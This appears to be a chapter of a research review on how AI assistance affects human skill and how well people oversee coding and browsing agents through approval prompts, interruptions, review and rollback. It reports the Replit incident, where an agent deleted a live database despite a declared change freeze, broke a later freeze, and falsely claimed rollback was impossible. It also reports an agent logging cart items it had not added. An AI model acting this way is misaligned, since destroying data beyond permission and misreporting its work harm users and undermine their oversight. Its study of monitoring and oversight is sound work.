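The students who used Balepur and colleagues' coding agent understood their own code less well, and developers reported a similar problem in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey from November. They said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and had less control over its design. They also said they read less documentation and less often used a debugger to step through code line by line. Yet they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before, so they may be repairing code with less of the close reading that teaches them how it works.

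People can finish a job without understanding it. In *ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment on changing unfamiliar code, participants with AI succeeded more often than those without. One participant made a required change correctly with a single request to the AI. Another handed over most of the coding and never finished. A third planned the work carefully and did very well with AI. With so few participants, these cases show only that delegating can succeed or fail.

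In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed a much larger group, 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and rated whether AI had changed the effort they put into six mental activities. For five of these, such as recalling facts and putting ideas together, they reported less effort in 69 to 79 per cent of the relevant examples. For evaluation, which includes checking quality, they reported less effort in only 55 per cent of examples and more effort in 16 per cent.

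Participants said they had thought critically in 59 per cent of the tasks. The odds of reporting critical thought roughly halved with each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale (a change of −0.69 in the log odds). People who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report thinking critically.

Self-reports like these are good evidence of why people skip checks. Some respondents thought the task was trivial, some lacked the knowledge to judge the answer, and a sales representative with a daily quota had no time to check. But the survey can't show that anyone's thinking got worse. Workers who reported less effort may have thought less, or the AI may have made the same thinking easier, and Lee and colleagues found that respondents sometimes confused the two. The link between confidence and checking doesn't establish causation either. People may check less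 because they trust the AI, or they may trust it because they are using it for easy tasks. Six of the seven researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells such assistants.

### Learning a new programming library

Researchers have to test people without AI to find out whether they learn less with it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 mostly junior programmers. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do other work while they wait for a task to finish. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could read their code and write the correct solution on request, and the other group had no AI. Everyone knew a quiz would follow.

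The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI ran into more errors, including errors in using Trio, and had to fix them alone. Anthropic, which makes coding assistants and published an account of the trial, suggests that this practice taught them.

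The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Manner of use | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on the AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
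| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Weighted by the number of people in each row, the last three rows average about 69 per cent, roughly the same as for the programmers without AI, and the first three average about 33 per cent. So some people still learned while using the assistant, and those who asked it only about concepts were also among the quickest.

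The two highest scorers let the AI write their code, as did the people in the first row. The main difference was that the highest scorers asked questions about the code afterwards. The people who used the AI to find their mistakes scored worst and took longest. This is a reason to doubt that users will learn as long as they write the code themselves, since they may miss the most instructive part if the assistant does all the debugging.

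These groups are tiny, however, and because people chose how to use the assistant, those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The researchers also used the quiz results to sort the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring ones, so the two halves of the table were bound to differ. The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show who would remember Trio a month later.

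### Answers or hints

Shen and Tamkin compared AI with no AI, so we can learn little from their study about the level of automation. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) reports a more direct test, an experiment with nearly a thousand students in a Turkish high school. Two of the groups used the same model, GPT-4, but one got answers where the other got hints.

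The students had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam without notes or computers. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes only, with a plain chatbot as well, or with a tutor version that gave step-by-step hints and had instructions not to reveal the answer.

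| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The score for each AI group is the average score without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's version. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The version with hints more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores about the same.

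Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with hints overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A student's rating of an assistant is therefore a poor measure of what the student has learned from it.

The two versions differed in more than their level of automation. Bastani and colleagues report in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, that the plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time. The hint version had the correct solutions in its instructions, along with teachers' notes on common mistakes. Students with the plain chatbot might therefore have done badly because it misled them, rather than because it did their work for them.

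The researchers separated these explanations by estimating how the results varied with the chatbot's error rate on each problem. On problems the plain chatbot always got right, it raised practice scores by an estimated 36 points, and the hint version raised them by 34. Nearly all of the hint version's advantage during practice therefore seems to come from its reliability.

On the exam, however, students who had used the chatbot scored an estimated 3.5 points below the students without AI, even on problems whose practice versions the chatbot always got right. On the same problems, students who had received hints scored 2.9 points above those without AI. The chatbot lowered exam scores by about 5.4 points on average, so roughly two thirds of the harm would remain if it made no errors. This supports the researchers' view that students used the chatbot as a crutch, as does their most common message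 to it, "What is the answer?" But the 3.5-point difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of automation level than its headline figures suggest.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would rarely get such problems wrong. A plain chatbot would probably raise practice scores much more now, but students could still ask it for the answer.

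### When help teaches

The hints in Turkey did no harm, but they taught no more than books did. Other kinds of help have taught more. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* describes a review of 50 studies which found that intelligent tutoring systems, an older kind of software that teaches students individually, can match human tutors. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people maths problems with hints by human tutors, hints by ChatGPT or no hints. ChatGPT's hints produced significant learning gains compared with no hints, and these gains did not differ significantly from those produced by the tutors' hints.

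Restricting AI help doesn't always improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students studied an economics text for 25 minutes, then took a test without AI. Some could question an AI tutor throughout the study period, some only after ten minutes of reading, and some not at all. Students with unlimited access did best, scoring 0.34 standard deviations above those with no tutor. The delayed group, which the researchers had expected to benefit from having to think for themselves first, scored 0.13 above those with no tutor, a difference that was not significant. The difference between the two AI groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.066).

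The kind of task may explain why open access helped in Germany and harmed in Turkey. The economics students in Germany only had to understand a text, so the tutor could explain the material but had no exercise to do for them. The school students in Turkey had problems to solve, and their practice scores counted towards their grades, so they had a good reason to ask for answers. The benefit in Germany was concentrated among students who started with lower scores and those who said they were less prone to procrastination and distraction.

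Both experiments tested students within the same session, whereas *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, stronger signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower growth in skill, but this association did not appear among users whose names were also on the rosters of two elite programming competitions. Among newer users who reached the university competition, a larger shift towards AI was associated with better results where AI was not allowed.

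One explanation is that elite programmers use AI to practise better, while many others use it to avoid practising. Another is selection, because the competitions admit people based on what they can do without AI, which excludes anyone whose skills have suffered. Shorter studies have a similar problem when participants choose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Some of those who asked may have done so because they were already slower.

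### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this rate at four Polish centres that began using an AI tool in late 2021.

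The tool marked possible polyps on the screen. After the centres introduced it, they switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

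Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

If the tool caused this, it counts against the proposal that harm begins only when automation helps to choose an action. The tool only marked areas on the screen, and the doctor decided whether each one was a polyp and what to do about it.

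But a before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have seen patients with fewer adenomas or worked faster. The researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which would be expected if their early results had been unusually good by chance.

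With the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. A change in patients would also explain the figures, since it would lower the rate with and without AI. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers such differences a major concern, even after the adjustments.

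Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and three months is a short time in a career of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and motivated without it. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill, and might reverse quickly.

A Norwegian trial is consistent with this possibility. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

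| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last period were 0.93 times those in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so the Norwegian result makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely for these doctors, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

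Both results could be right if the harm lasts only while the tool is in regular use, because the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and they may have been improving anyway, which could hide some harm from the AI. Neither study had a comparison group that never used AI.

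Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though growing experience could again have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, so the case against the boundary between analysis and action is only as strong as that study.

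### Skills that people may not need

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it any more. Anthropic expects programmers to have less need to remember the exact wording of commands and more need to design systems. Lee and colleagues' respondents spent less effort on gathering information, and few of them would want to go back to doing it by hand.

This argument is not enough to dismiss Shen and Tamkin's result, because their quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which they chose as the skills people need to supervise AI-written code. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 58 people described difficulty checking the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. Someone who has never learned to write a lookup formula can still check a few discounts by hand, but may not think to test the formula with a missing name.

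A more reliable assistant can make up for a less skilled user, up to a point. Suppose an assistant gets 10 per cent of formulas wrong and an experienced user catches three quarters of the mistakes, so 2.5 per cent of formulas end up wrong. If a better assistant gets 2 per cent wrong, and the user is now so out of practice that they catch only a quarter of the mistakes, 1.5 per cent end up wrong.

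The calculation leaves out the times when the user has to work alone. A patient whose colonoscopy is done on a day when the AI is off depends entirely on what the doctor can see. The calculation also assumes that the user once had the skill. Accountants who lose their skill at writing formulas can probably relearn it, but a beginner who has always asked for the answer would have to learn it for the first time.

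## Approving, interrupting and undoing an agent's actions

An accountant who can no longer write a lookup formula can still stop an agent from using a bad one. Users can refuse an action before it happens, interrupt the agent while it works, or review the result and undo any mistakes, and each of these requires different knowledge.

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old customers from a database. The user means people who have closed their accounts, but the agent takes this to mean everyone who hasn't ordered for a year and prepares to delete them.

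| Chance to correct | What the user sees | What the user has to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the deletion | The command, with a choice to allow or refuse it | Which records the command selects, and whether losing them matters | The user can't read the command, or allows it out of habit |
| Interruption | A running list of the agent's actions | That the agent has picked the wrong customers, before it deletes them | The user is busy elsewhere, or the deletion takes less than a second |
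| Review and undo | A shorter customer list and a summary | Who should still be on the list, and how to get them back | The list looks tidy, or no backup exists |

### Prompts before an action

An approval prompt seems to give the user the best chance to stop an action, because nothing has happened yet, but the user may need technical knowledge to answer it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example based on the company's own incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code project), and the agent tried to delete branches from a remote server. To refuse that command, the user would have to notice that it applied to the server and not just to their own computer.

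Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier figure was 93 per cent. Anthropic thinks many people click through prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't establish whether users are catching dangerous actions. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and 10 of the actions are dangerous. A user who judges every request correctly approves 99 per cent of them. A user who refuses 30 requests at random approves 97 per cent, and will probably let all 10 dangerous actions through.

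Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

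The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. People would probably be more careful with their own customer records. The drop over a session is consistent with people tiring of prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous command. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

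In auto mode, Claude Code's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six commands that the model allowed, so combining both sets of refusals would have raised the share to 89.6 per cent.

Mistakes in real work are harder for the reviewing model to judge. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the model missed 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" knows whether that includes overwriting the project's history, whereas the model has to infer it. So users still have useful knowledge, even though the 1,053 testers seldom noticed a bad command.

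Anthropic has an interest in these comparisons because it sells the agent and wants people to leave it running longer. It still advises them to review high-stakes changes themselves.

By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking for approval. Many of these rules let it run any program in a language such as Python, which allows almost anything, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

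Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better one. But they are evidence that users don't simply approve anything put in front of them.

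### Interruptions during the work

Interrupting an agent doesn't require the user to judge every action, but they have to be watching at the right time. A level 6 system on the 1978 scale gives the user time to veto an action before it happens, but an agent working without approval prompts doesn't have to. It may spend ten minutes reading files and then delete a database table in a fraction of a second.

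Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, short enough for most people to watch. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Bainbridge thought even a motivated person could not watch a display on which little happens for more than half an hour, and these turns now exceed that limit.

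The same study compared newer and more experienced users:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20%, among people with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, among people with around 10 sessions | About 9% |

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions had nothing to do with a mistake, such as when users already had enough help to continue alone (7 per cent) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7 per cent).

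The agent can also stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. These questions help when the agent detects that a request is unclear. They help less in the customer database case, where the agent has misread the request and doesn't detect anything to ask about.

### Whether experienced users still check

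One reading of these logs is that people stop checking as they get used to the agent. Automatic approval becomes twice as common, and even experienced users leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic prefers another reading, that users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This would explain why automatic approval and interruptions both increase.

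The increase in interruptions is evidence for Anthropic's reading, since users who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. But although the rate nearly doubles, it rises only from 5 turns in 100 to 9, and The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same study that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Some of the increase in interruptions may also be the same corrections made at a different time. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the prompt, while someone with automatic approval has to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance however attentive the user is. The averages also don't show that the same people both approve actions automatically and interrupt often. Some experienced users might approve everything without looking, while others keep the prompts on and interrupt often.

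The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who gave up on Claude Code after a bad experience never reached that group. Some newcomers may have kept the prompts only because they were the default at the time.

A change in the number of interventions is hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this fall as a sign of a better agent, and the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations could be right, in which case the number of interventions alone can't show whether people are supervising well.

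A study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that developers did little real-time monitoring of coding agents and relied more on reviewing the work afterwards. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of a web-browsing agent, eight of 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else.

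Experienced users probably step in more often, mostly over problems that are easy to see, such as a slow agent or a wrong approach. There is much less reason to think they would catch a brief, dangerous command in the middle of a long job.

The logs don't show whether users stopped the right actions. To find out, researchers would also have to examine the turns that nobody interrupted, identify the harmful actions in them, and work out whether the user could have known in time. Some harm is only noticed days later, such as when a colleague looks for a missing customer record. Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying conversations by hand because of privacy limits.

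### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing work afterwards lets users choose when to pay attention. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how this worked for 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

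By April 2026, active developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. If reverts are a good measure of mistakes, the company doubled its output without a loss of quality.

But people were also looking at the changes less:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
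|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5 times. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

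A mistake leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and decides to cancel the whole change. The share of changes that people revert is therefore

share reverted = share with a mistake × share of mistakes noticed × share of noticed mistakes reverted.

The share of changes that people revert can stay the same even as they miss more mistakes. In an invented example, 4 per cent of changes contain a mistake, people notice three quarters of the mistakes, and they revert half of those they notice, which is 1.5 per cent of all changes. If 6 per cent of changes contain a mistake and people notice only half of them, they still revert 1.5 per cent of all changes, but the share with an unnoticed mistake rises from 1 to 3 per cent.

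He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there. But bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests on the same estimate. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out more defects, outages or harder-to-maintain code. This conclusion is fair, but it is much weaker than a claim that the extra code was as good as the old.

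The fall in human review may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed a smaller share of changes with traces of AI use than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it.

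Controlled studies can measure missed errors directly, because the researchers know where the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. If 50 of 1,000 assessments were wrong, at these rates reviewers would catch 22 errors, miss 28 and raise 95 false alarms. Fewer than one in five of their objections would be right, which might discourage people from acting on them.

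An agent's report of its own work can mislead a reviewer too. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' three studies, 12 people used an agent that could operate a web browser. One participant's order was supposed to contain pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In another task, participants used the agent to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result.

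The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people used it to find errors in finished work. They were faster than with the original display but not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

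Wu and colleagues had 20 regular users of agents review finished jobs that contained errors. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, and some errors were impossible to find from the final output alone. Someone reviewing the shortened customer list would therefore need to compare it with the original list and the record of closed accounts. Checking that every remaining customer had ordered recently would not reveal the agent's misunderstanding.

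### The database that Replit's agent deleted

A user who finds a mistake still has to know whether they can reverse it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from ordinary instructions. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

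Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, he also had a written rule in the project that the agent must show him every proposed change and get explicit permission. The software did not enforce this rule, so the agent was able to run a database command without asking him. Two days after reporting the deletion, he tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

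The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin believed the agent at first, but he later tried the rollback and it worked. The Stack noted that Replit's instructions had said rollbacks included database changes.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, its response included an apology and the explanation that it had "panicked". That explanation is poor evidence of why it ran the command, because the same system had just been wrong about the backup. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim that the data was gone. A user in his position needs a way to check what is recoverable without asking the agent that caused the damage.

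Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and said it was improving rollbacks and working on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Separate databases protect the live data even if the user approves a bad command, while a better rollback helps only after the damage has happened.

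Undoing an agent's actions can still take several steps. Replit's rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and even then it restores only the development version. Users have to restore the live database separately, which doesn't restore the application's code, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. The history goes back 7 days on the Core plan and 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. A Core user who believed a false message that the data was gone, and waited eight days, could no longer be able to recover it.

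Restoring an earlier state can also remove good work. If an agent deletes the wrong customer records on Monday and the user restores Sunday's database on Thursday, three days of orders may disappear. The user must then copy those orders back or recover only the missing customer records, and both require knowing what changed in between.

Sometimes a user can't restore data erased by an agent without help. Fortune (2026) describes a later case in which a setup mistake on a new laptop led an agent to erase a live system. The system's owner, Grigorev, eventually recovered the data with help from the cloud provider's support staff. He said he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent both make and execute the changes.

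### Actions that cannot be undone

Restoring a backup doesn't undo an email that an agent has already sent. If the agent had told the customers whose records were deleted that their accounts were closed, the company could restore every record and apologize, but the customers would still have read the first message. The company may get a refund for a payment, but that depends on the recipient or the bank, and the money may be missing when a bill is due. If an agent publishes a password, its owner can change it but can't identify everyone who copied it.

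Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions by agents using its models through its developer interface were irreversible. The estimate is based on nearly a million actions, which Claude classified from limited context. Some of the actions may have been tests with no real effects.

Even if irreversible actions are rare, many jobs can include one. If each action had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a job with 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). But these actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so many long coding jobs would have none and some short jobs would have several.

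Whether a command can be undone can depend on the situation. Programmers use "git reset --hard" to return their files to the last saved version. This does no harm if they have saved everything, but otherwise it can discard hours of work. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode now checks for unsaved changes before running such a command. It also checks whether code is going to a private or a public location, since a company can correct a bad upload to its own server but can't reliably recall one that strangers have downloaded.

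When an action is irreversible, the user has to prevent the mistake, usually at an approval prompt. If Anthropic's estimate is right, prompting only before irreversible actions would average fewer than one prompt per hundred actions. People might read these rarer prompts more carefully. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. The software also has to identify irreversible actions in advance, and Replit's agent failed to identify whether its deletion was reversible even afterwards.

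## Designs that aim to combine high automation with control

Several designs leave most of the work to the automation but give the user better chances to direct it. One is to have the agent write a plan that the user can edit. The agent that prepared to delete the wrong customers had taken "old customers" to mean people who hadn't ordered for a year, well before it wrote the command. A user who saw that definition in a plan could correct it in a few words, even if they couldn't read a database command. Other designs split the work into steps, let the user take over partway, or display what the automation is doing.

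### Editing the plan before the run

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used tasks with correct answers. The tasks in the Excel experiment on plan mode had none, so that experiment couldn't show whether planning prevents mistakes. He and colleagues recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks or produced unusually poor plans. Participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 to do six simulated everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action, such as a payment or a booking.

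About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, while the others had to accept it as it was. Separately, about half could approve, comment on or replace each action as the assistant carried out the plan, while the others let it work alone. The researchers chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

| Share of correct results | No involvement | During the run only | In the plan only | In both |
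|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six jobs | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions in one step. Because the assistant could take only one action per step, it never made the second unless the user split the step. The alarm plan needed no changes, and users who edited it often made it worse. The trip plan was fine, but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Users could correct that during the run, but not by editing the plan. The averages for all six jobs did not differ significantly.

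A rough calculation shows how many plans must be flawed before editing helps. Suppose an assistant's plans all resemble either the currency plan or the alarm plan, and p is the share that are flawed. If nobody supervises the run, editing gains 10 percentage points on a flawed plan and loses 20 on a correct one, so it helps on average only if 10p > 20(1 − p), or when more than two thirds of the plans are flawed. If users also supervise the run, editing gains 13 points and loses 7, so it helps on average once more than about 35 per cent of plans are flawed. Two jobs are too few to give reliable thresholds. Still, better models will write fewer flawed plans, and the harm from needless edits may then outweigh the benefit of fixing flawed plans.

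People were also poor at recognising flawed plans. Among those who could not edit, 79 to 97 per cent, depending on the plan, said they trusted a flawed plan to give a correct result. Being able to edit did not significantly improve people's judgement of plans. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". The plans looked right at first glance because they had a clear structure and covered most of the request. The flaw in the currency plan was rather artificial, since it depended on a rule from the tutorial that each step should contain one action. But people trusted the other two flawed plans about as much, and those had steps that could lead the assistant to choose a wrong action.

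The assistant got about a third of the jobs wrong even when the plan was correct, mostly because it filled in the wrong details or failed to produce a usable action.

Editing the plan made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and people were less confident in the plans they had edited. The group involved in both stages took longer, and the researchers paid them for 10 minutes beyond the expected 30.

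The best reason to edit a plan may be to add something the agent doesn't know. For example, the user with the customer database knows who counts as an old customer. The experiment leaves this reason out because its instructions were fairly complete, so participants had few preferences of their own to add.

### Correcting assumptions step by step

An assistant can also list its assumptions and let the user change them. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues built two such tools after watching 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT (*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, 2024). The 15 people used 36 of their 301 prompts to correct the AI's wrong assumptions.

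One of the new tools, Stepwise, divided an analysis into small steps. At each step it showed its assumptions, let the user edit them, then wrote and ran the code before suggesting the next step. The other, Phasewise, covered the whole analysis in three phases. It listed its assumptions about each relevant column of data, then wrote a plan, then wrote the code. Users could edit all three.

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data used both tools and a plain chat, all based on GPT-4 Turbo. They did two tasks with each. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI, working without help, got every task wrong in ten trial runs. For example, when asked for the five highest-rated Nivea products, it overlooked Nivea's sub-brands.

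| | Plain chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people thought they had finished, but with a mistake left | 13 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Tasks not solved within 15 minutes | 1 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Average time per solved task | 9.1 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 11.0 minutes |

People felt significantly more in control with both new tools and found it easier to check the work and step in when something was wrong. But the differences in missed mistakes and in time were not statistically significant. Too few tasks went unsolved to compare, because the experimenter told people when a mistake remained and gave hints. The first row of the table is therefore the best evidence of how well people corrected the AI by themselves. Those results were better with the new tools, but chance could easily explain the difference.

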